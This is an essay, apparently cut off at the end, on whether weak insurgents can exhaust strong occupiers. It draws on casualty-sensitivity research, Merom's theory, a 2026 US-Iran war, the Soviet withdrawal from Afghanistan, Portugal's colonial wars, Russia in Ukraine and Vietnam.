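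Vietnam shows how much can depend on that judgement. The article divides the American war into four overlapping contests, of which the United States won two and lost two. A footnote classifies the war as a whole as opposite-approach, because the contest between American direct attacks and guerrilla defence decided it, but the list of cases at the end of the article classifies it as same-approach.

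The list also classifies the Algerian war and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as same-approach, presumably because the French and Soviet armies used barbarism against guerrillas. Under this classification, the theory wrongly predicts that the great power would win in all three of the most famous modern cases of a weak side outlasting one. If all three were classified as opposite-approach instead, the weak side would have won 17 of the 25 wars in that group, and the theory would fit the data better.

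In a later dataset, researchers rate how much a government emphasised each tactic relative to the others, rather than assigning each war to a single category (*STAC Codebook and updated Bibliography September 2019*, 2019). This suits a war like Vietnam much better, although the ratings still depend on the researchers' judgement.

Arreguín-Toft's categories also leave out a government's campaign to win the population's loyalty, which Schu points out is neither a conventional attack nor barbarism. Arreguín-Toft did note that bribes, amnesties, power sharing or political reforms affected the outcome of eight wars, including those in Malaya and Cyprus. He also praised the US Marines who lived alongside village militias in Vietnam, though he thought their method needed more time than the United States had. But the four pairings don't include these methods, so they can't show whether an occupier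 who made concessions would do better than one who attacked.

What counts as a defeat matters too. Arreguín-Toft recorded stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. One defence of this is Kissinger's maxim that a conventional army loses if it does not win. A stalemate may well be a failure for an occupier that wanted full control of a country, but it is different from giving up and going home. The Korean War, which ended close to where it started, counts as a loss for the strong side. So does the Tamil rebellion in Sri Lanka, which the list dates to 1983–90, although the government went on fighting and destroyed the rebel army in 2009.

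Judging a war's outcome too early can also make the strong side look more successful than it was. The publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft's book presents the American war in Afghanistan as a success for the right strategy, won in a few months in 2002, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021.

### When the strong side wins the fighting and leaves anyway

Schu's most damaging criticism concerns the theory's account of Vietnam. Arreguín-Toft concedes that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969. The North then reduced the fighting, pulled back some of its troops and waited another four years for American opinion to force a withdrawal. Schu concludes that the two sides' willingness to continue, rather than the match between their strategies, decided the war.

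Algeria raises the same problem. The four pairings predict a quick French victory, but French torture in Algiers damaged the war effort politically. Arreguín-Toft concludes from this that barbarism can win a war but "invariably backfires" if the aim is long-term political control. This is a reasonable reading, but it relies on domestic opposition, as Mack's theory does.

Arreguín-Toft could answer that he never meant strategy to replace political will as an explanation. In his theory, a badly matched strategy prolongs the war, which gives political opposition time to grow. The North could wait only because it still had forces and places to put them. On this reading, his theory explains how a weak side stays in a war long enough for the occupier's politics to matter, and Mack's theory explains what happens next.

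## Do casualties turn democratic publics against a war?

Mack assumed that an occupier's losses abroad turn into opposition at home. Researchers can test this in democracies with polls, and the loss they have studied most is the death of a country's own soldiers. Casualty sensitivity is how much public support for a war falls as those deaths mount. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

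### Mueller's logarithm

John Mueller began this line of research in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), using polls from the Korean War (1950–53) and Vietnam. Pollsters had asked Americans whether entering the war had been a mistake, and Mueller counted "no" as support. He compared the answers with the total number of Americans killed, wounded or missing by the date of each poll. In a passage that *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"* (2007), a critical blog post, quotes at length, he reported that support began at much the same level in both wars. It then fell by about 15 percentage points each time total casualties grew tenfold:

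support = starting level − 15 × log₁₀(casualties)

The logarithm of 100 is 2, that of 1,000 is 3, and so on. Suppose support stands at 60% after 100 casualties. It should be 45% after 1,000 and 30% after 10,000. The first 15-point fall took 900 more casualties and the second took 9,000. If the country then suffers another 900, the formula gives a fall of only

15 × log₁₀(10,900 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.6 points

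so the same number of casualties costs about 27 times as much support early in the war as it does later. In a passage on Iraq reproduced in the blog post *Mueller on Iraq*, Mueller explains that a war loses its reluctant supporters quickly, and those who remain are harder to shift. This is awkward for insurgents who hope to win by inflicting losses at a steady rate, because each year of the war buys them less.

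The 15-point figure doesn't apply to every war. By early 1944 the United States had lost far more soldiers in the Second World War than it would lose in Korea, yet only 14% of Americans thought they would later see entering it as a mistake. Over half of Americans called the Iraq War a mistake when about 1,500 soldiers had died, while the same share didn't say so of Vietnam until nearly 20,000 had died.

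Mueller (2000), in *Public Opinion as a Constraint on U.S. Foreign Policy*, explained such differences by what people thought was at stake. Americans believed that Japan and Germany could eventually threaten them directly. Korea and Vietnam seemed important at first as part of the Cold War, but less so as losses mounted. After 1965, for example, Indonesia turned away from communism and China turned inward, so losing Vietnam looked less dangerous. RAND's *Americans Will Back Military Action Overseas* (2005), which draws on about 100 opinion surveys, also found that the perceived stakes were the key belief predicting support. This agrees with Mack, although he inferred the stakes from which side could invade the other, whereas these researchers used people's stated opinions.

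### Do the deaths cause the decline?

Total casualties can only go up during a war, so if support goes down for any reason, it will correlate with total casualties. It would also correlate with the total rainfall since the war began.

*War, casualties, and public opinion* (Gartner and Segura, 1998) reanalysed Mueller's data and found that recent casualties also mattered, particularly when losses were accelerating. Gartner and Segura (2021) later added the hometowns of the dead, and found that recent and local losses explained opinion on Korea and Vietnam better than the logged national total did. Deaths still reduce support, as Mueller found, but a person's reaction depends on how recent the deaths were and how near the dead had lived.

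Researchers disagree about whether cumulative or recent deaths better explain the decline in public support for the Iraq War. Bahador and Walker's *Did the Iraq War Have a Body Bag Effect?* used more than 400 polls from the war's first six years. It found that cumulative deaths explained the decline better, both while the fighting was escalating and while it was easing.

Sidman and Norpoth (2012), in *Fighting to win*, doubted that deaths had much effect on public support for a war. They filled some gaps in the old polling record with similar questions, counted only soldiers killed in action, and used a statistical method that can handle months without polls. They estimated how support changed with each tenfold rise in deaths.

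| What the estimate allows for | Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths alone | 20.5-point fall | 9.6-point fall |
| Also the tendency of opinion to persist from month to month | 16.0-point fall | 9.2-point fall |
| Also major events and a new president | 1.6-point rise | 3.6-point fall |

Even in the first row, the two wars look less alike than Mueller thought. In the last row, deaths have almost no effect, and events explain the changes in support instead. China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950 lowered support by about 22 points, and the Tet offensive of 1968, a communist attack across South Vietnam, eventually lowered it by about 14. In polls on the Korean War, for example, support fell from 63% in September 1950 to 39% in December, whereas deaths alone would predict a fall from only 52% to 47%.

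These numbers don't fully support Sidman and Norpoth's conclusion that casualties had "little to no effect." The Korean estimate rests on 27 months of polls and is so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from a 27-point fall to a 30-point rise. China's entry into the war also increased American deaths, so attributing the whole drop in support to China's entry ignores the part those deaths played. For Vietnam, Sidman and Norpoth stress that support was the same in November 1967 as in November 1964, despite three years of losses. But their own figures show that it rose from 47% to 57% by January 1966, then fell back before Tet.

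A better test would compare people who differ only in whether they have just heard about a death. Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Losing on the Home Front?*, came close to this with surveys from countries that had troops in Afghanistan. Some respondents happened to answer shortly before their country lost soldiers and others shortly after, and those who answered after were more likely to want a withdrawal. The effect was weaker when a big sporting event had crowded the deaths out of the news. This is good evidence that deaths can move opinion, at least for a while and when people hear about them. It doesn't show whether thousands of such effects together produce Mueller's curve.

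### Success and party loyalty

Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler studied American opinion on Iraq around the 2004 presidential election and separated two questions that earlier work had treated as one. People's willingness to tolerate more casualties depended mainly on whether they expected the war to succeed, while their decision to vote for President Bush depended mainly on whether they thought invading had been right. Each judgement also changed the effect of the other.

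This is consistent with Mueller's finding if deaths reduce public support more when people think the war is failing. It also suggests a second way for insurgents to exhaust an occupier, by making victory look impossible.

Sidman and Norpoth found the same pattern in a Gallup poll from February 1968. About seven in ten of those who thought the United States was making progress in Vietnam supported the war, compared with two in ten of those who thought it was losing ground. But people who already support a war may say that it is going well, and a single poll can't show which opinion came first.

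People who turn against a war don't necessarily want to leave it. In 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to widen the Korean War and win it. Americans sided with MacArthur two to one. In a survey that June, 70% of Truman's supporters in the dispute backed the war, but only 45% of MacArthur's did. Many of those dissatisfied with the war wanted more force, which does not help an insurgent. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, the share of Americans who wanted to send more troops also jumped, although it subsided within days.

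Adam Berinsky makes a more radical argument in his 2009 book *In Time of War*. He argues that attacks such as Pearl Harbor affected public support for American wars, but that support mostly followed partisan conflict at home. Few people work out the costs and benefits of a war for themselves, and most take cues from politicians they trust. Berinsky also found that Americans' guesses about the death toll in Iraq varied wildly, and that the accuracy of a person's guess had almost nothing to do with their opinion of the war. People who don't know how many soldiers have died are unlikely to be following Mueller's formula.

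Some cases don't fit this view well. Prominent American politicians said little against invading Iraq, yet many Democratic voters opposed it from the start. In work discussed by the political science site Good Authority, Hayes and Guardino suggest that some of these voters were following foreign leaders whose objections were in the news. That would mean voters still take cues from leaders, but not always from those of their own party. During the Korean War, Democrats sided with MacArthur over their own president by about five to four.

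Berinsky disagrees with Gelpi and colleagues, since he gives people's own judgement of the war a much smaller role. He disagrees only partly with Mueller, because casualties could still affect voters indirectly, through what politicians and journalists say about them. Politicians know the death toll, and an opposition party has more to gain from criticising a war as the death toll rises.

### How opinion reaches the government

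Elections are the most obvious way for a public to act against a war. Harry Truman chose not to run again in 1952, and Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican who seemed able to settle the Korean War, won. Lyndon Johnson withdrew from the 1968 race during the Vietnam War. But George W. Bush won re-election in 2004 while American soldiers were dying in Iraq, so casualties don't reliably remove a leader.

Leaders also change their plans in advance. According to Mueller's 2000 paper, polls suggested that Americans might accept 1,000 to 2,000 battle deaths to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. President George H. W. Bush did not reveal that he wanted war until after the 1990 congressional elections, and he had his commanders agree to a limit on casualties that implied at most about 2,000 deaths. Ronald Reagan withdrew from Lebanon a few months after the 1983 bombing, and the public readily accepted the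 withdrawal. In such cases an enemy may get results just by threatening to inflict losses.

Legislatures matter because they give the opposition somewhere to organise. The French parliament could also bring down the government, and did so repeatedly during the Algerian war. But legislators in some systems may be more tolerant of a war because they respond to losses among their own constituents. A member of the US Congress answers to one small part of the country, and at any time most of the dead come from elsewhere.

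The effect of conscription on public support is unclear. Mueller found that opposition to the wars in Korea and Vietnam was not significantly linked to being at risk of the draft or having close relatives at risk. Young Americans supported the Vietnam War more than older ones did. Support for the Iraq War fell even though the American soldiers there were all volunteers or reservists.

Mueller thought the public disliked anti-war protesters so much that their unpopularity may have cancelled out whatever they gained by drawing attention to the war. He allowed that they could still have influenced people in power, which opinion polls would not show.

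### Merom's educated minority

In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), the political scientist Gil Merom argues that democracies lose such wars because they can't sustain the brutality that winning would require, and that a fairly small part of society prevents them from using it.

Three conditions make this possible. First, the state depends on its citizens for soldiers and money, which Merom calls instrumental dependence. Second, some citizens disagree with the state about how many lives the war is worth and how much cruelty it justifies, which he calls the normative difference. Third, these citizens, who come mostly from the educated middle class, have enough political relevance to affect policy through the press, universities, courts and parties. In an undemocratic state they might object just as strongly but have no way to change policy.

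The government then faces a trade-off. If it fights with restraint, more of its own soldiers die and people ask what the soldiers are dying for. If it protects them with heavy bombing, torture or collective punishment, it provokes moral opposition. There may be no level of violence that keeps both kinds of objection low enough and still defeats the insurgents.

Governments often respond by hiding their actions or punishing critics, which creates a third grievance. In 1958 France seized copies of *La Question*, in which the journalist Henri Alleg described how French paratroopers had tortured him in Algiers. People with no strong opinion about Algeria could now object to censorship in France. In September 1960 a group of 121 writers, academics and artists signed a declaration defending conscripts who refused to fight. Merom finds a similar sequence in Israel after it invaded Lebanon in 1982.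 Reservists refused to serve there, and huge crowds in Tel Aviv protested against a massacre of Palestinians by Israel's Lebanese allies.

Merom's theory explains how opposition can matter while most people still support a war or don't think about it much. The opposition that matters in his theory comes from a vocal minority of educated people with access to newspapers and politicians. Educated people in general need not oppose the war, so the theory is consistent with Sidman and Norpoth's findings that better-educated Americans were more likely than others to support the Korean War, and that education made no clear difference to opinion on Vietnam in early 1968.

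The theory is weaker as a prediction. Merom's main modern cases are Algeria, Lebanon and Vietnam, all wars in which the democracy failed, so they can't show how often an objecting minority fails to stop a war. Britain sent conscripts to Kenya in the 1950s, held very large numbers of people in brutal camps and still crushed the Mau Mau rebellion, though Kenya became independent in 1963. Algeria doesn't fit perfectly either, because France used great brutality and won most of the fighting, and de Gaulle had his own reasons for leaving.

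If Merom is right, a state that needs fewer citizens to fight has less reason to listen to them, though it may still need their money.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The war is a useful test because few Americans died while the price of petrol rose sharply. It differs from the wars Mack and Merom wrote about, since the United States has not occupied Iran and Iran is a state with a regular army.

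By late July, 18 American service members had died, according to The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Petrol had gone from about $3 a gallon just before the war to just over $4. One in three Americans supported the war. At 18 deaths, Sidman and Norpoth's simplest equation for Vietnam would put support at about 70%. (The poll questions differ, and the equation was never meant for so few deaths, but that is a very large miss.)

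Deaths turned Americans against earlier wars, but the timing suggests that higher prices did not cause most of the opposition to the Iran war. Approval had been below 40% since the first strikes, before the war could have had much effect on household budgets. By comparison, about 70% of Americans had backed the Iraq War in its early months and about 90% the war in Afghanistan. People may have opposed the Iran war because they saw no good reason for it, since 69% said in July that President Trump had not clearly explained the goals. Party loyalty may also explain some of the opposition.

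Prices may have shifted opinion more than casualties did. Gulf News' *US poll finds little support for Iran war* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of adults in an AP-NORC poll that month said the war had not been worthwhile. About two-thirds also called it highly important to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, Trump's stated aim, but more said the same of keeping petrol prices low. Approval of Trump's handling of Iran fell from 34% in June to 28%. That month also brought nearly two weeks of heavier fighting and more American deaths, so the poll can't separate the effect of prices from that of casualties.

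Expectations of success were also low. In June most respondents to a CBS News poll (2026) suspected that the war had not stopped Iran's nuclear programme and thought it had not been worth it. By late July, CBS News found that most expected the war to last months or years longer, though Trump had first predicted four to five weeks. In early October *Iran Conflict Remains Deeply Unpopular*, a Pew Research Center report (Hartig, 2026), put disapproval of Trump's handling of the war at 65% and approval at 33%. Pollsters word their questions differently, but opinion seems to have stayed roughly where it started.

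In November Trump's Republican Party lost both chambers of Congress. ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance blamed the war, and that 34% of voters called it "crucial" to their vote. The share was much higher in NBC's exit poll because it asked a looser question. *Exit Poll* (Thies, 2026) reports that 74% called the war a crucial or major factor, and 63% called the military action the wrong decision.

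Bolt (2026), in *Here's What a Review of 50 Midterm Polls Reveals*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, attributes the defeat to the economy instead. ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026) gives this some support. About three-quarters of voters rated the economy as not good or poor, and they complained about much more than petrol. But the two explanations overlap, because the war had raised prices. Voters are also not very good at reporting why they voted as they did, and a Democrat who would never have voted Republican can still say the war was crucial to their vote.

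Maxey, a scholar of international relations, argued in the journal *Daedalus* in 2025 that the main problem left by the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan was how leaders misuse or bypass public consent, more than public opinion itself. The Iran war fits that description. Trump started it without majority support, and a White House spokeswoman said in July that he would not make decisions based on "fluid opinion polls". After the midterms, Trump said he would "do it again". The Constitution bars him from another term, so voters can punish him for the war only through his party.

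## Can an authoritarian occupier be exhausted?

The Soviet leaders who invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 faced no competitive elections. They minimized press coverage of the war and kept sensitive details off soldiers' gravestones. The Soviet Union still withdrew nine years later, although the insurgents had no means of driving its army out. Some records of the Politburo, the committee that ran the Communist Party and in effect the country, are now public, so we can see fairly well who gave up and why.

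### From invasion to withdrawal

The communist People's Democratic Party of Afghanistan seized power in April 1978 and soon faced a widespread rebellion. Moscow refused up to 13 requests for combat troops (Halliday 1999, *Soviet foreign policymaking and the Afghanistan war*). By late 1979 the regime was losing ground, its leader Hafizullah Amin had ordered his predecessor's murder, and some Soviet leaders feared that Afghanistan would host American missiles. Five of them agreed informally, in Leonid Brezhnev's office, to send troops, and the Politburo approved the decision on 12 December. Soviet forces killed Amin and installed a rival, Babrak Karmal, who expected them to stay for six months.

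Soviet troops ended up fighting the mujahideen, Islamic insurgents who had a sanctuary in Pakistan and received weapons paid for by the United States and Saudi Arabia. *A Long Goodbye* (Kalinovsky, 2009), a history of the withdrawal, stresses how limited the Soviet war was. Moscow never sent more than about 120,000 troops and made no organised effort to attack the bases in Pakistan. Roughly 35% of the troops guarded roads. The rest could clear an area of insurgents but not stay to hold it, the dilemma Mack described.

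Some Soviet leaders had doubts about the war in Afghanistan early on. Georgii Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister, later wrote that by 1981 most of the realistic people in the leadership knew that force would not solve the problem. Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, told the UN Secretary-General in March 1983 that the Soviet presence was not in Soviet interests. But Andropov was ill, relations with the United States got much worse that autumn, and the next leader, Konstantin Chernenko, intensified the fighting.

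Mikhail Gorbachev took over in March 1985, and that October he told Karmal that Soviet troops would be gone by the following summer. Karmal warned that Moscow would then have to come back with a million soldiers. At a Politburo meeting the next day, Gorbachev read out citizens' letters about crippled soldiers and grieving mothers, and nobody objected to leaving. In February 1986 he publicly called the war a "bleeding wound" at the party congress.

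The troops were still in Afghanistan when summer came. Gorbachev replaced Karmal with Mohammad Najibullah, the head of the Afghan secret police, and raised the war again in the Politburo on 13 November 1986. He warned that without a new approach it could last another 20 or 30 years, according to the Wilson Center's translation of the official record, *CPSU CC Politburo Meeting Minutes (excerpt)* (1986). He wanted to end the war in one year, or two at most, with half the troops leaving in 1987 and the other half in 1988.

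Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, then explained why more fighting would not help. Soviet soldiers had occupied every piece of Afghanistan at some point, yet most of the territory was in rebel hands. His 50,000 men trying to close the border could not do it. The army could keep the situation as it was for a long time, but, he said, "We have lost the battle for the Afghan people." Andrei Gromyko, one of the five men who had decided to invade, agreed that the most important thing was to stop the war. He added that the Afghan army was losing as many men to desertion as it conscripted.

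Gorbachev said that people were getting used to the war and that the Soviet Union had to "get out of this mess", according to his foreign-policy aide's own notes from the meeting (Chernyaev, 1986, *Politburo on Afghanistan*).

Even so, almost nothing happened for another year. The leadership settled on a timetable only in the autumn of 1987, according to *Afghanistan and the Soviet Withdrawal 1989* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2009), and Gorbachev announced it publicly in February 1988. In April Afghanistan and Pakistan signed the Geneva Accords, promising not to interfere in each other's affairs, with the United States and the Soviet Union as guarantors. Moscow had always assumed that American weapons would stop flowing to the mujahideen once its troops left. President Reagan had talked in 1985 of all outside forces withdrawing, but by 1988 his government insisted on continuing to arm the mujahideen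 (National Security Archive, 2019). Moscow accepted this and withdrew anyway, and its last troops crossed the border on 15 February 1989.

### What the war cost

The National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Letter on Afghanistan* (1988) is a translation of an internal letter in which the Soviet leadership told party members that the country had lost 13,310 dead, 35,478 wounded and 301 missing by the beginning of May 1988, and that the war was costing 5 billion rubles a year. The official count at the end of the withdrawal was 13,826 dead. A later book by the Russian General Staff gives 26,000, though Kalinovsky could not find the source of that figure.

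Far more Afghans than Soviets died in the Soviet-Afghan War. The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (2015) cites a rough scholarly consensus that the war killed at least a million civilians, 90,000 mujahideen, 18,000 Afghan government soldiers and 14,500 Soviet soldiers. The mujahideen therefore lost about six fighters for each Soviet soldier killed, a ratio similar to Algeria's.

These losses were small for a country of some 280 million people. France had about a sixth of that population and lost nearly twice as many soldiers in Algeria. Even if the higher Soviet figure is right, France lost about six times as many soldiers relative to its population. By Halliday's account, peacetime incidents killed over twice as many Soviet soldiers in a year as the Afghan war did.

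The financial cost was also manageable. State planners put the cost of the Soviet force and of military aid to Kabul at about 1.6 billion rubles in 1984 and 4.1 billion in 1987. Even the 1987 figure was only about 5% of the 77.3 billion ruble military budget that Gorbachev announced in 1989. The real budget was probably larger, which would make the war's share smaller.

### Did the Stinger missile force them out?

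A popular American explanation is that the mujahideen won on the battlefield once the CIA gave them the Stinger, a shoulder-fired, heat-seeking anti-aircraft missile. Soviet forces relied heavily on helicopter gunships, and the insurgents had little to use against them before the Stinger. In a typical version of this view, published in the Foreign Service Journal (2005), the missiles "turned the tide" by ending Soviet control of the air.

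The dates count against the idea that Stinger missiles made the Soviets decide to leave Afghanistan. The mujahideen first fired Stingers in September 1986, eleven months after the Politburo had agreed in principle to withdraw. The Politburo set a deadline in November 1986, two months after the missiles arrived, but neither the minutes nor Chernyaev's notes record anyone mentioning them. Akhromeyev talked about the border, the peasants and the weakness of the Afghan government.

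Soviet pilots also adapted. They flew at night, or very high or very low, and fitted devices to confuse the missiles. This made their bombing less accurate and probably deadlier for civilians. An article in Small Wars Journal concludes that the Stinger was an effective weapon but had little or no influence on the decision to withdraw, which seems right. The surviving records also give little reason to believe that the missile discouraged Moscow from changing its mind in 1987, when the withdrawal was stalled, although it is possible.

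The insurgents mattered even if the Stinger made little difference. If they had collapsed in 1982, the Politburo would have had no reason to reconsider the war. Sanctuary in Pakistan and foreign weapons kept them fighting, and their survival made every Soviet success temporary.

### New leaders, or an old problem?

Sarah Mendelson, a political scientist, puts more weight on politics in Moscow. In *Changing Course* (1998) she argues that reform-minded experts had opposed the war for years but had little influence until Gorbachev came to power. He promoted them and pushed conservatives out of the leadership, which allowed him to act on their ideas.

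Gorbachev listened to reformist advisers. Before he became leader, he had commissioned about 110 papers from them, a few of them on Afghanistan. The change of leader mattered, since Andropov's doubts in 1983 had not led to a withdrawal.

Halliday raises two good objections, however. Leaders promote experts who already agree with them, and other experts had endorsed the invasion. Halliday thinks the main cause of the change was the war itself, from which Soviet leaders had learned that they could not win.

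The Politburo records also fit poorly with Mendelson's division between reformers and conservatives. Gromyko and the generals, who were not reformers, wanted the war to end. Eduard Shevardnadze, the reformist foreign minister, was among the most reluctant to abandon Najibullah, and in January 1989 he proposed leaving some troops behind.

### The search for an orderly exit

Kalinovsky asks instead why the Soviets took so long to leave, and his answer is that they feared losing prestige. Soviet leaders had presented their country as the protector of poor states against imperialism, and they thought its other allies would lose confidence if Kabul fell. Gorbachev told the Politburo in February 1987 that they could leave quickly and blame their predecessors, but that India and the African states were worried. So he kept trying to make the Afghan government able to survive, through a new leader,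 offers to share power with opponents, and UN-sponsored talks.

Gorbachev could spend three years on this because the war put little strain on the Soviet Union. Insurgents usually hope that a growing burden will make an occupier leave, but this one was light enough for the occupier to delay acting on a decision it had already made. American policy did not help, because some officials in Washington wanted to keep Soviet forces in Afghanistan and do them as much harm as possible. According to Jack Matlock, then on Reagan's staff, the United States was ready in late 1985 to stop arming the insurgents if Soviet forces left, but Gorbachev did not take up the offer.

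The deadlock finally broke, partly because all these efforts had failed and partly because Gorbachev had more to gain elsewhere. By late 1987 he was close to an arms control treaty with the United States, and the war was in the way. De Gaulle had been similarly impatient to get on with his plans for Europe.

### Soldiers, families and republics

Rafael Reuveny and Aseem Prakash argue in *The Afghanistan War and the Breakdown of the Soviet Union* (1999) that historians have underrated the damage the war did inside the Soviet Union. They say the war discredited the army, showed the non-Russian republics that Moscow's forces could be resisted, gave those republics a shared grievance, and led to veterans' groups and franker journalism outside the party's control.

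The war in Afghanistan caused real discontent in the Soviet Union. In 1983 some unregistered mullahs in Soviet Tajikistan forbade Muslim burial for soldiers killed in the war, and in 1985 Chechen recruits clashed with officers rather than fight fellow Muslims. The CIA and Pakistani intelligence smuggled thousands of Korans in Uzbek across the border, hoping to cause trouble. By April 1985 the party and its newspaper *Pravda* were receiving a flood of letters about the war, many of them signed, which took some courage. One general wrote that he could not explain to his men why they were there.

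But Kalinovsky found no sign that any of this alarmed the Politburo much. Officials responded to the unrest among Muslims with resolutions about better propaganda. Gorbachev himself loosened the censorship in 1985, and he read the letters aloud to help persuade his colleagues. He used public discontent more than he gave in to it. Reuveny and Prakash may well be right that the war weakened the Soviet Union, but most of the effects they describe came too late to explain a decision made in 1985 and 1986.

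### What ran out, and in whom

The mujahideen made about a dozen Soviet leaders stop believing that their soldiers could create an Afghan government able to survive on its own. The Soviet Union still had soldiers and money, and its public could not have forced a withdrawal. Gelpi and his colleagues found something similar among American voters, who tolerated casualties much better when they expected to win. The Soviet loss of belief led to a withdrawal only under a leader with other priorities.

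Soviet leaders also gave up less than the withdrawal suggests. Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov told the Politburo in early 1987 that it was "better to pay with money and kerosene, not with men", according to notes published by the Wilson Center. After the withdrawal, Moscow kept sending Najibullah weapons and supplies, and his government survived until April 1992, a few months longer than the Soviet Union. So the mujahideen wore out Moscow's willingness to fight with its own troops, but they defeated its ally only after the Soviet state had collapsed, mostly for other reasons.

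### When the soldiers give up first

A Soviet colonel named Tsagolov wrote to the defence minister in August 1987 to criticise the war in Afghanistan. The army expelled him after he tried to make his views public in a magazine interview. In Portugal, officers who had tired of the country's colonial war overthrew the government.

Portugal, a dictatorship since the 1920s, fought insurgents in Angola from 1961, Guinea-Bissau from 1963 and Mozambique from 1964. Over 13 years it lost more than 8,000 soldiers from a population of about nine million, which is roughly twenty times the official Soviet loss in Afghanistan relative to population. Conscripts commonly served two years in Africa, many young men left the country to avoid service, and career officers served repeated tours.

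The Portuguese army was in serious trouble in Guinea-Bissau but had largely contained the insurgents in Angola. The regime still refused to negotiate. In 1973 it tried to relieve a shortage of officers by giving former conscripts a quick route to regular commissions, which infuriated the captains who had earned theirs the slow way. Their protest grew into a conspiracy, the Armed Forces Movement. In February 1974 General António de Spínola, who had commanded in Guinea-Bissau, argued in a book that Portugal could not win by force, and the government dismissed him. The officers seized power on 25 April, and by the end of 1975 all three colonies were independent.

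The French generals who rebelled in Algiers in 1961 to continue the war failed, while the Portuguese captains who rebelled to end theirs succeeded, partly because so few people were willing to defend the regime. The insurgents fighting Portugal had exhausted the will of the men its rulers depended on, but not the will of the rulers themselves.

This route is hard for insurgents to plan on. It took more than a decade, and it might not have happened when it did without a clumsy decree about promotions. It also requires an army independent enough to organise in secret, which many dictators take great care to prevent.

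### Do autocracies have a better record?

Afghanistan and Portugal show that an autocracy can give up, but two cases are too few to tell how often that happens. Merom expects autocracies to give up less often than democracies. In a passage that the journal Azure quotes, he writes that less democratic states should meet "fewer and lesser domestic obstacles" when they fight brutal small wars.

For a long time the evidence was thin. Zhukov complained that research on regime type and success against insurgents lacked a firm empirical basis. Lyall (2010) pointed out in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* that most studies had looked only at democracies, so they could not show whether any losses were due to democracy or whether all kinds of government often lose these wars. The earlier studies also did not allow for other differences between the wars. For example, a democracy fighting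 insurgents is often a foreign occupier, while most autocracies are fighting rebels at home, and foreign occupiers tend to do worse whatever their system of government.

Lyall used a dataset of insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and a technique called matching, which compares each war fought by a democracy with wars fought by autocracies under similar conditions. This isolates the effect of regime type as far as possible. After matching, democracies were no more likely to lose than autocracies, and their wars were no shorter.

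Simple counts support the same conclusion. According to an article on the defence site War on the Rocks, a RAND study of insurgencies up to 2010 found that autocracies won 16 of the 40 they fought and lost 12, with mixed outcomes in most of the rest. The article considers this record almost as good as that of democracies. Autocracies can be more ruthless, but they also suffer from corruption, learn poorly from their mistakes, and can't use much of their military power.

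Other researchers have questioned the finding that regime type makes no difference. Some argue that democracies prevent many insurgencies by providing better services, so the ones they do face are harder to defeat. Democracies may therefore be better at counterinsurgency even if they win no more often than autocracies, although statistical work that tries to correct for this has still found no clear effect on who wins. Others argue that "democracy" is too broad a category. Some statistical work finds that democracies lose more often when they also give minorities a real share in politics, perhaps because such governments are less willing to be ruthless, which would support part of Merom's argument.

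These figures have a more basic limit as evidence about occupiers. Most of the autocracies in them were fighting on their own territory, where they had nowhere to withdraw to and losing could mean prison or death for the rulers. Far fewer autocracies occupied a foreign country and could go home, and matching can't increase the number of those cases.

### How much can an autocracy bear?

Russia's war in Ukraine gives some idea of how many deaths an authoritarian government can withstand when its leader regards a war as vital. It is a war between two states with regular armies rather than an insurgency. They have fought along a continuous front since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Ukraine has held most of its own territory.

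By the end of 2025, estimates of Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine ranged from around 200,000 to more than 300,000. Even the lower figure is over 14 times the official Soviet toll in Afghanistan, in less than half the time and from a country with about half the population. Russia passed the Afghan toll within months and kept fighting, so deaths on that scale are not always enough to exhaust an autocracy.

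Vladimir Putin has described the war as a matter of life and death for Russia. Ukraine had no prospect of conquering Russia, so by Mack's reasoning this should have been a limited war for Moscow, with the usual quarrels over whether it was worth fighting. Putin did not treat it as one, and he had the power to impose his view. Arreguín-Toft raised the same problem with Mack's theory, but this case is much more extreme.

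The Kremlin has still been careful about whom it sends to fight. When it called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country. Through 2025 it avoided another call-up on that scale and relied on prisoners and on volunteers attracted by very large payments. It also made criticism of the army a crime. It presumably took these steps because it thinks there is some limit to what Russians will accept, even if nobody knows where that limit is.

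The most dangerous challenge to Putin came from armed men, as in Portugal. In June 2023 the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his fighters towards Moscow, but he was demanding new military leaders, not an end to the war, and he called off the march within a day.

Gorbachev withdrew from Afghanistan after far smaller losses than Putin faced in Ukraine. The two men differed in how much they thought was at stake and in what they could expect from more fighting. Putin's army was still taking territory, slowly and with enormous losses, so he could tell himself that another year would bring him closer to winning. Gorbachev had less reason to think so, because Akhromeyev had told him that Soviet soldiers had already been everywhere in Afghanistan.

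## Did the Vietnam War end through exhausted American will or conventional defeat?

The last American troops left South Vietnam on 29 March 1973. On 30 April 1975, North Vietnamese tanks and infantry captured the presidential palace in Saigon, the southern capital, and South Vietnam surrendered. These events had different causes, though people often treat them as a single American defeat. The United States gave up a war that its army could have gone on fighting, while South Vietnam surrendered because its army had collapsed.

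The communist government of North Vietnam wanted to unite the country under its rule. It supported the Viet Cong, communist insurgents in the South, and sent regular troops to fight beside them. President Lyndon Johnson committed large American ground forces in 1965, when the South seemed about to lose. His commanders also hoped to win by exhausting the enemy's will. Mueller quotes General William Westmoreland, who led the American forces, promising in 1967 to "just go on bleeding them" until the North's leaders had to reconsider.

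### How the Americans left

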